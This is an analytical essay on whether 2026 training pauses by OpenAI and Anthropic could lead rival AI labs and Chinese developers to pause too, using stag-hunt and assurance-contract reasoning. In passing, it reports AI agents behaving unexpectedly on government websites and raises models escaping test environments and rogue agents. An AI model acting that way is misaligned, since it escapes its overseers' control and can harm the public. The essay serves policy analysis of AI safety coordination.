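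The incidents can't be the whole explanation either. Axios reported that every major AI laboratory had recently disclosed cybersecurity incidents, yet when Nolan wrote on 2 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading laboratories had revealed a pause. OpenAI's incident was the most serious, which might explain some of the difference. These two companies may also employ more people who would object if there were no pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff who worked on safety or ethics had already left.

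### What the July statement may have changed

Employees had made their views public in July in *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement with 1,171 signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry later credited it with the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Pacing the frontier success story?" in a post that Nolan quoted.

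The timing doesn't rule this out, but the statement didn't ask for a pause. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it asked the US government to help prepare ways to coordinate later, and didn't ask anyone to change pace immediately. According to Nolan, the incidents prompted the statement, so they could also have prompted the pauses. OpenAI had also halted some internal use of its models immediately after its incident, which it would surely have done without the statement.

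Still, the statement differed from the 2023 letter in ways that might have mattered inside the companies. Its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A manager who wanted to stop a training run in August could be fairly sure that many colleagues would support the decision and that senior people would not see it as disloyal.

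Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's caution can spread to others through the people it hires. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

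If Amodei is right, a rival might copy a pause to keep its researchers, without forming any view about whether Anthropic would stay stopped. In the stag hunt, losing staff lowers the payoff from continuing alone and so lowers the belief threshold. But a company can keep its researchers happy with a short, well-publicised halt that does little to slow it down. Amodei is also judging the success of his own strategy. Similarly, Nolan thought both companies appeared to be using their pauses to compete to look the most attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow so much that customers left.

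### Three endorsements in nine hours

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but "the details need working through". Berkowitz, who reported these times, added that it was not yet clear whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant.

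Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, only taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm it. A company that thought it was already taking adequate time could therefore endorse the essay in full without changing anything. None of the three endorsements, as Berkowitz reported them, came with a halt to any stage of development.

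Altman's statement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 is the closest thing to a sacrifice from that day, but Amodei's essay didn't cause it. Fortune released the interview on Saturday, but Altman gave it on Friday, before the essay appeared. OpenAI had also already stated its position on slowing down. Three days before the essay, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should stop, and offered to work on voluntary ones with other laboratories whether or not the government helped.

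Musk is therefore the most likely to have changed his public position that day. Even so, the endorsements could have changed what each company expected of the others. The experiments with non-binding messages suggest that such statements help people who want to coordinate, and here the leaders of three companies had replied publicly, on the same day, to a proposal from the head of a fourth. But they were replying to an essay, and no company had started a pause that they could join.

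### The September halt as a test

Around 26 September, after reports that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. KQED reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, after tightening its controls and barring internet access during frontier training.

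OpenAI's halt was the year's best opportunity for a rival to join a pause. OpenAI announced the halt while it was still in effect and set no end date. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had all just agreed publicly that the industry should slow down. If they had only been waiting for somebody to go first, they could have stopped then. Two months later, Lotz (2026) reviewed the autumn's delays in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* and mentioned no company that had halted training alongside OpenAI.

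We shouldn't conclude too much from that. OpenAI had just disclosed new incidents, so its pause would have taught a rival little about its willingness to stop in general. OpenAI could also have met its condition for resuming on any day. A rival that halted an expensive run in response might have been the only company still paused within a week. In 1958, Eisenhower made the Soviet Union a conditional offer that specified what it would get by stopping. OpenAI's announcement included no such offer.

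### What Meta, Google and SpaceX did

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took almost the opposite view to OpenAI's. In August he published an essay, "The Future Is for Everyone", which argued that superintelligent AI should be spread as widely as possible among individuals instead of staying with a few companies, governments or institutions. PYMNTS presented it as a reply of sorts to OpenAI's slowdown. Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power gives Meta a reason to continue even if its rivals prove they are sincere. He would see an agreement between two or three companies on how fast AI should advance as part of that concentration.

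Meta also resumed releasing open-weight models in August, and on 8 September it launched Muse, an AI agent that books hotels, shops and cancels subscriptions. People in the United States and Canada downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first 12 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (*OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙，AI竞赛的“胜负手”变了*). Meta's market value grew by over $200 billion after the launch, and its shares rose by more than 11 percent on 21 September alone. Meta had earlier raised its planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure to as much as $145 billion.

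The dates make it unlikely that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, the response that the theory of strategic substitutes predicts. Meta launched Muse only three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its August halt, and a company can't plan and build such a product in three weeks. Meta's share price jumped on 21 September, before OpenAI announced its second halt. TMTPost warns against treating one company's gain as the other's loss, since testers did not rate Muse's underlying model among the best and people liked Muse mainly because it was easy to use. OpenAI had also kept its products running throughout. Meta's success that autumn shows that a developer could do very well without pausing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's pause helped Meta.

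Meta was also divided. Its chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. A rival trying to predict what Meta would do would have to guess whose view matters more, and it is probably Zuckerberg's.

Google's behavior is harder to interpret. Some of its senior people signed the July statement and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but the company had disclosed no pause of its own by early September, and Lotz's account at the end of November mentions none. That is compatible with Hassabis's answer in January to a question about a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Zuckerberg was arguing against a pause, so nobody could be certain that Meta would join one. In that situation, a chief executive would have carried on whether he sincerely wanted a joint pause or never intended to stop.

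Musk's record makes his endorsement particularly weak evidence. He signed the 2023 letter and announced a competing AI company four months later. By September 2026 that company was part of SpaceX, and Musk was calling for restraint again. He may have wanted a joint pause all along and refused to stop alone, but his rivals would still be unwise to rely on him to stop first.

OpenAI, at least, does not seem to have been reassured. It has complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards. If this is honest, OpenAI had not learned what it most needed to know about its rivals from months of statements and disclosed pauses. But the complaint is also an argument for rules that bind everyone, so OpenAI might have made it even if it were well informed.

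### A pause without an incident

Anthropic's delay of 30 November is the hardest to attribute to the summer's incidents. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted it, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. Anthropic kept selling its current models.

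A pause without an incident is much better evidence of influence, by the reasoning in the worked example. But OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, so Anthropic had no ongoing halt to match. Amodei offered the delay as a first step towards voluntarily following the federal legislation he was proposing, so he may have been thinking more of Congress than of his competitors. He also made clear that he was not inviting a general halt. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

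Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day, proposing evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz described it as echoing Amodei's concerns. They could hardly have worked out a new policy in a few hours, so both companies were probably responding to the same political situation, with a new Congress about to take office. Their proposal was for later, and Lotz reported no new halt at OpenAI. In the first days of December, it was too early to say whether any rival would delay a run of its own.

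### How much did the delay cost Anthropic?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reached a very different figure. Its model estimates that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is about 5 to 7 percent of the time that pretraining was stopped. The reason seems to be that Anthropic's research and development continued. While the company waits to start the big run, its staff can improve their methods and train other models, which will benefit the eventual run.

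Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The group estimates that the wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The table gives the group's median estimates for this wait and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

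| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A short wait can produce a longer delay because it applies to each new model, and each model arrives later partly because the previous one did. These figures have wide uncertainty ranges. The AI Futures Project also wants a much broader halt than Anthropic does, which is a reason to be a little careful with its low estimate for the pretraining delay, though its other estimates are not negligible.

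These numbers affect how much a rival should infer about Anthropic's sincerity. In the earlier costly-signal example, an opportunist gained 6 units by convincing a rival and lost 2 for each week of halted training. It would lose 12 units over six full weeks, so only a cautious developer would stop for that long. But if six weeks without pretraining set a developer back by only three days, the opportunist would lose less than 1 unit. It would accept that loss for a chance of slowing its rivals, so rivals could infer almost nothing from the pause.

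The true cost is probably somewhere between the two. The AI Futures Project estimated the delay to dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic also cares about revenue, which depends on when it has a better model to sell. In the LessWrong scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day during a pause, but it also can't release one new model or finish training the next, so that figure is far too high for a delay to one run. The staff transfers also slow model improvement for as long as those people would otherwise have been working on it. OpenAI's new monitoring is an ongoing expense too, because it uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

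Rivals such as Google and OpenAI can judge all this better than journalists can, because they know from experience how a late pretraining run affects a schedule and whether a company could make good use of its chips in the meantime. But they still can't see whether Anthropic's run would have been ready in November. The waiting period would slow Anthropic more, but most of that delay is still to come, and Anthropic has so far called it an experiment. A rival would have to see the company keep to it for several models before treating it as much of a sacrifice.

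### What data would settle the question?

Weekly records of the computing power each developer used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing would be the most direct evidence. Totals wouldn't be enough, because a developer can cut one stage and give the chips to another. With the breakdown, one could check whether training fell after a company's own incident or after a rival's announcement. If Anthropic's training fell around 1 August and then recovered steadily, that would point to the incidents as the cause. A second fall, or a slower recovery, after 18 August would suggest that OpenAI's disclosure also had an effect.

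Release dates are public but much less reliable, since poor performance, late chips or a government's objection can also delay a model. OpenAI told the White House in August that it planned to delay releasing Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Without that explanation, outsiders would not have known why the model was late.

Internal documents written before the public announcement, when nobody was yet preparing an explanation for the press, could show what the decision-makers were thinking. If they show that Anthropic's executives discussed in October whether Google would follow a delay, and would have shortened it had they expected Google to ignore it, then expectations about rivals affected the decision. If the documents cover only weight security and alignment tests, those expectations probably didn't. Documents from companies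 that kept training would be at least as valuable. A memo showing that Google considered matching OpenAI's September halt but decided against it for fear of Meta would be strong evidence of a stag hunt, while one showing that Google saw the halt as an opportunity would be evidence against one.

None of this measures beliefs directly. That would require asking employees and outside forecasters, before and after each announcement, to estimate the chance that each named rival will halt a particular stage of training within three months. Suppose Google staff had put that chance at 20 percent for Anthropic on 29 November and 35 percent a week later. The delay would have changed what they expected. If Google's own training then continued exactly as planned, either 35 percent was below its belief threshold for pausing, or Google was in a prisoner's dilemma and would have continued whatever it expected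 Anthropic to do.

In the same survey, OpenAI's staff could predict how Google's staff would answer. If both groups raised their own forecasts for Anthropic but each assumed the other had dismissed the delay as publicity, the announcement would have informed both without creating common knowledge of Anthropic's intentions. Publishing the results might correct that mistake, but it would also spoil the next measurement, because people who had read them would no longer be reacting to the pause alone.

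## Can a pause by American companies change what Chinese developers expect?

Even if every American developer agreed to pause, Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai could keep training, and their models are already close to the best American ones. Dario Amodei concludes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

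### How much slowing can a lead pay for?

Berkowitz quotes Amodei, who wrote in September that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei thinks those projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this argument and disputes it.

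Suppose American developers lead by six months and both sides otherwise advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, Chinese developers catch up after six months. If the Americans work at half speed, the lead lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. The total delay is six months in every case, but slowing down instead of stopping spreads it over a longer period.

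A six-month lead is too short for Amodei's own plan. In his September essay, he hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He would make up the difference by restricting China's access to chips, which should lengthen the lead, and by seeking an agreement with China. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China Joins*, he has also said that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, though he rates the odds as very low and thinks neither Anthropic nor the United States should stop alone. He is in the position of a stag hunt player who doesn't expect the other side to cooperate.

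The limit has not constrained anyone much yet. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. China is hardly a reason to avoid halts of that size, though it is a reason to be careful about a long halt to all AI research.

### How long is the lead?

Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more", according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. The report also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were close to the American frontier while costing much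 less to run.

A gap of 2.7 percent might take a month or a year to close. Tests that nearly every good model passes make the gap look smaller than it is. Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real lead may be longer than they show.

The difference in computing power is far larger. A paper Anthropic published in May cited an estimate that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. That comparison exaggerates the Chinese shortage, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent computing power in foreign data centres. Anthropic thinks that if Washington closed such loopholes, the lead in capabilities could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to a summary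 from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That would give Amodei roughly the extra time he wants, but only in 2028. He fears that rogue agents could do enormous damage in 2027.

Computing power may matter more to the argument than the current gap between models. A developer can follow a leader fairly cheaply, partly by training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), but it can't overtake the leader that way. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, an American pause would slow them once they ran out of newer models to copy, because they would need a great deal of computing power to go further. The American lead would then shrink by less than a month for each month of the pause. However, nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on distillation, and American companies have a motive to exaggerate it.

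### What the lead does to each side's choice

The table shows where the two countries would stand after a six-month American halt, if both would otherwise advance at the same speed.

| | American lead of 3 months | American lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| China stops too | China stays 3 months behind | China stays 18 months behind |
| China continues | China is 3 months ahead | China is 12 months behind |

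If the United States has a short lead, it loses first place by pausing when China doesn't, so it needs to be very confident that China will join before it stops. It needs less confidence with a long lead because it would lose less if China kept going.

China gains six months by continuing in either case. If China cares most about being first, those months are worth more when they would let it overtake the United States. If it mainly dislikes being far behind, a joint halt looks worst when the lead is long, because it would freeze the gap at 18 months. A long lead therefore makes it safer for the United States to stop first, but doesn't necessarily make China more willing to follow.

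Goldstein and Salib think the second concern is decisive. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they argue that China will not agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. Suppose China values a joint pause in second place at 5, and continuing while the United States pauses at 8. China would then continue even if it were certain that the Americans would stop. A threat that lowered the value of continuing by 4 would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which China's choice would depend on what it expected the United States to do.

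The threat could also backfire, because many people in Beijing already see American calls for restraint as a way of holding China back. Alternatively, both sides could stop after China had caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. China would find that much easier to accept, but the United States would lose the entire lead that Amodei wants to preserve.

A very long lead also carries risk. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 FP Analytics report that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Amodei sees a lead as room to be careful, but Chinese leaders could see it as a reason to act while they still can.

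### Pause first, negotiate afterwards

The AI Futures Project agrees with Amodei that the lead is short, but concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing to China while looking for ways to slow China down.

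This plan limits the loss if China refuses, because the pause would end when the talks did. Suppose the talks take three months and would certainly fail without a pause. If a deal is worth nine times as much as three months of lead, the pause is worthwhile as long as it gives the talks at least a 10 percent chance of success. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would value a deal much more and would accept a much lower chance of success.

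China gains from every week of talks. A government with no intention of making a deal could keep negotiating and offer small concessions while its developers caught up. The Americans could set a deadline, but China could wait for it to pass. American officials would have to judge from China's behaviour in the talks whether it was stalling, and they would disagree about that, as they did about Gorbachev.

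An early pause would still be better evidence than anything American companies have offered so far. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. If people in Beijing expect this, then unlike another essay, a long halt that plainly reduced the United States' lead would contradict that expectation.

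Ma said this about a month after OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt and Anthropic disclosed its own. Either he hadn't heard of the halts or he didn't think they counted. The second view would be reasonable, since the companies seem to have lost little by halting.

### When the companies and the president disagree

President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that at the end of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping on 25 September, Trump said he intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. KQED reported that OpenAI announced its second halt in training at about the same time, within hours of disclosing new incidents that Friday. Chinese officials could have read both Trump's statement and OpenAI's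 that weekend.

Other American leaders had already sided with Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said it was important to stay ahead.

A company's pause is weak evidence of what its government would do. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington would keep American developers stopped if China stopped too. Suppose also that a government that would do this is four times as likely as any other to order a halt itself. If Washington orders a halt, the official's estimate should rise to 31 percent. If a single company halts instead, and such halts are only 1.2 times as likely under such a government, the estimate should rise to about 12 percent.

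Chinese developers can also infer little from one company's pause about what other leading American companies will do. When Anthropic delays a training run, Moonshot still has to compete with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Moonshot would have more reason to revise its plans if all four American companies stopped, but each of them would expect the US government to object, and perhaps to award contracts to whichever company resumed first.

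A Chinese developer isn't free to respond as it likes. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Even a Chinese chief executive who trusted Anthropic completely might need the government's approval to stop. In that case, an American pause would have to change what the Chinese government expects of the American government, and a private company is poorly placed to do that.

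American companies can change one another's expectations more easily than those of Chinese developers, but competition from China would still limit how long they pause together. If OpenAI and Google both trust Anthropic and both expect China to continue, they may join a pause only for as long as the American lead lasts. If one company thinks the lead is six months and another thinks it is three, the joint pause will probably end after three.

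### What Trump and Xi agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the White House announced that these talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," would cover risks and benefits and take place by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

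China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November meeting in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said the summit produced "no specific new AI developments", which suggests that the US government didn't consider the channel a large step.

Neither government promised to slow anything down. Still, a working channel between them could change expectations in a way that company pauses have not. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped its test environment, Beijing would have more reason to believe the warning than to believe an essay, because Washington would be admitting something embarrassing to a rival. But the governments might not share the warning with Chinese developers, and any developers that did hear of it might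 not know whether their competitors had.

Xi sounds closer to Amodei than Trump does on the danger of AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Xi's remark commits China to very little, since a government could believe it was keeping AI under control while training as fast as possible.

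### How Chinese officials and researchers replied

Chinese officials first responded within two days of Amodei's September essay. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern AI.

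Chinese experts gave more specific reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei says pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's chips and computing power. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Some American critics have said similar things about the same companies.

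Xiang had read the essay correctly. Amodei does ask the United States not to sell powerful chips to China, and in November he again called for safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In its May paper on competition with China, Anthropic likewise wrote that the task was largely to avoid squandering the American advantage. This doesn't show that the fears about safety are insincere, because someone afraid of both rogue AI and a Chinese lead would ask for both safety coordination and export controls. A company that cared only about the lead might also ask for both.

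Stan remarked that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, explained this by arguing that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary business. This leaves Anthropic in an awkward position, because Beijing treats its demands for chip controls as the position of the United States, while the president's refusal to slow down makes its pauses look like a private matter.

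Official hostility is weaker evidence of what China would do than it seems. A government willing to join an equal pause would still reject a plan that came with chip controls. The Global Times, which collected most of these comments, is a state newspaper and was unlikely to print an expert who welcomed the plan. Other Chinese media have been more receptive. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that in January AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published an earnest and faithful summary of an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes one proposal for a pause as conditional and collective, with laboratories in several countries stopping together under effective verification. It reports much the same argument as Amodei's, that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without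 making anyone safer.

The position had not softened by December. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced its delay, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back progress. The Chinese experts also favoured global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

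All these people were responding to American calls for a slowdown, and none of them leads Moonshot, Z.ai or any other company whose training an American pause is meant to influence. Those companies may privately expect something quite different. Their releases in the summer of 2026 suggest only that they were still moving quickly before most of the American halts.

### What Americans believe about Chinese plans

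Amodei's limit depends on the belief that China would use an American pause to take the lead. There is good evidence that China is investing heavily and wants to depend less on American technology. Alibaba alone plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, and Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack as well as defence.

There is less evidence that China is racing specifically towards superintelligence. According to Brookings, China's national programmes mainly aim to get AI used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that China spent the year catching up, betting on open-source models and building a governance body to rival Western ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that China had also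 begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need to coordinate. In September 2026 Beijing rejected Amodei's plan and released its own updated AI risk framework.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as unquestionable doctrine. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a Chinese lead would consist of, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when a country would still have to build the drones. The answers directly affect the belief threshold. If a brief Chinese lead would do the United States little harm, pausing alone is less dangerous than Amodei assumes, and a much lower chance of Chinese cooperation would justify it.

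But China could ignore an American pause even without a plan for superintelligence. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories would keep training because better models are useful, and it might not think it was doing anything that needed to stop.

Each side also tends to see the other's wish to slow down or negotiate as weakness. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Ma explained the companies' calls to slow down in a similar way, saying that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Someone who holds that view could read a longer American pause as a sign of deeper trouble and conclude that China should press on.

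Evidence about the technology may have a better chance of changing Chinese expectations than a pause itself. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer argues that Beijing's rejection probably reflects geopolitics, and that its position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Detailed American accounts of what went wrong, and how to test for it, would help those companies find such signs sooner. Chinese developers could repeat the tests without trusting what Anthropic, OpenAI or Trump had said about their intentions.

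## What would let rivals rely on a pause and match it?

A rival can't easily check whether another company has stopped a training run, though it can repeat that company's safety test. Even if the rival believed the company had stopped, it might lose too much by joining the pause if others carried on. A tool that helps rivals match a pause therefore has to make them more confident that others will stop, or reduce what a developer loses by pausing alone or gains by continuing alone.

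### Pausing only if the others sign

Suppose developer A promises to pause training if developer B pauses, and B promises to pause if A does. Both can keep their promises forever without pausing, because each is waiting for the other to stop. They would do better to each promise to pause on a set date if the other signs too. A developer can then sign first without risk, because it keeps training until the other signs.

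Economists call this an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied these contracts in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). In their game, people offer money towards something they would all share, such as a streetlight, and get it back if the offers fall short of the price. They found that if the players know what the light is worth to one another and avoid plainly foolish strategies, they will pay for it whenever it is worth more than it costs.

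In the stag hunt used so far, a player gets 10 for a joint pause, 8 for continuing alone, 0 for pausing alone and 4 for racing together. If B signs, A gets 10 by signing too and 4 by refusing, because the contract lapses without A. If B refuses, A gets 4 either way. A can't lose by signing, so its belief threshold falls to zero. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, where, if B signs, A gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. The contract removes both the loss from pausing alone and the gain from continuing alone, as long as the signers keep to it.

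However, a developer that expects its rival to refuse has no reason to sign either. Alexander Tabarrok addressed this in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) by adding a bonus that the organiser pays to signatories if the contract fails. If a foundation offered a lone signatory a sum worth 0.5 and B refused to sign, A would get 4.5 by signing and 4 by refusing. Both should then sign, and the foundation would pay nothing. But a sum large enough to interest a frontier developer might be enormous, and the foundation would owe it if a single company refused because it thought a joint pause was bad for business, as Meta might well think.

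The organiser also has to decide how many signatures are enough. If four developers must all sign, and each independently does so with 90 percent probability, the contract takes effect about 66 percent of the time. If any three are enough, the probability rises to 95 percent, but a developer that expects the other three to sign can then stay out and race while they pause. It would want to do this in a prisoner's dilemma, though not in a stag hunt, and in a prisoner's dilemma the others may refuse to sign because they fear being exploited this way.

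Signing an agreement doesn't by itself stop anyone from cheating. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira modelled agreements with penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, developers race for supremacy in some field and can move faster by taking risks, and successful strategies spread. Punishing everyone who takes risks does harm when the danger is low, because it holds back useful work. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those who signed and then broke it. This led to good outcomes for society in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty.

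A penalty reduces the gain from continuing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 5, 0 and 2, suppose both developers have signed an agreement to pause and either pays a fine if it continues. A fine of 1 cancels the gain from cheating, but a developer would still have to be certain that its rival will pause before pausing itself. With a fine of 1.5, it would only have to think its rival at least 50% likely to pause, and with a fine of 2, it could pause whatever it expected its rival to do. These figures assume that somebody catches every breach. If half go unnoticed, the fines have to be twice as large.

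The sweeping result in Han and colleagues' paper deserves some caution, because a broadly similar model did poorly at predicting people's choices in the online AI race.

### What the laboratories have promised

No head of a frontier developer has publicly offered a contract like this. Hassabis and Amodei said in January that they would favour a pause if all their rivals joined, but they named no date or stage of training. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg story covered in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so a suspicious rival could conclude that OpenAI needed a pause anyway.

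OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Such statements may slightly raise rivals' expectations that others will cooperate, as the non-binding messages did in the laboratory, but a stated hope doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down.

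OpenAI's 2018 charter was more definite. It promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. But the promise depended on a rival's success, and OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival qualified.

Most written promises depend on the developer's own models instead. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer agrees to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has passed some level of capability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, points out that if-then commitments are only as good as the tests. A developer can keep such a commitment without trusting its rivals. But each developer will stop when its own model reaches its own threshold, possibly months apart from the others, so these commitments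 may never produce a joint pause.

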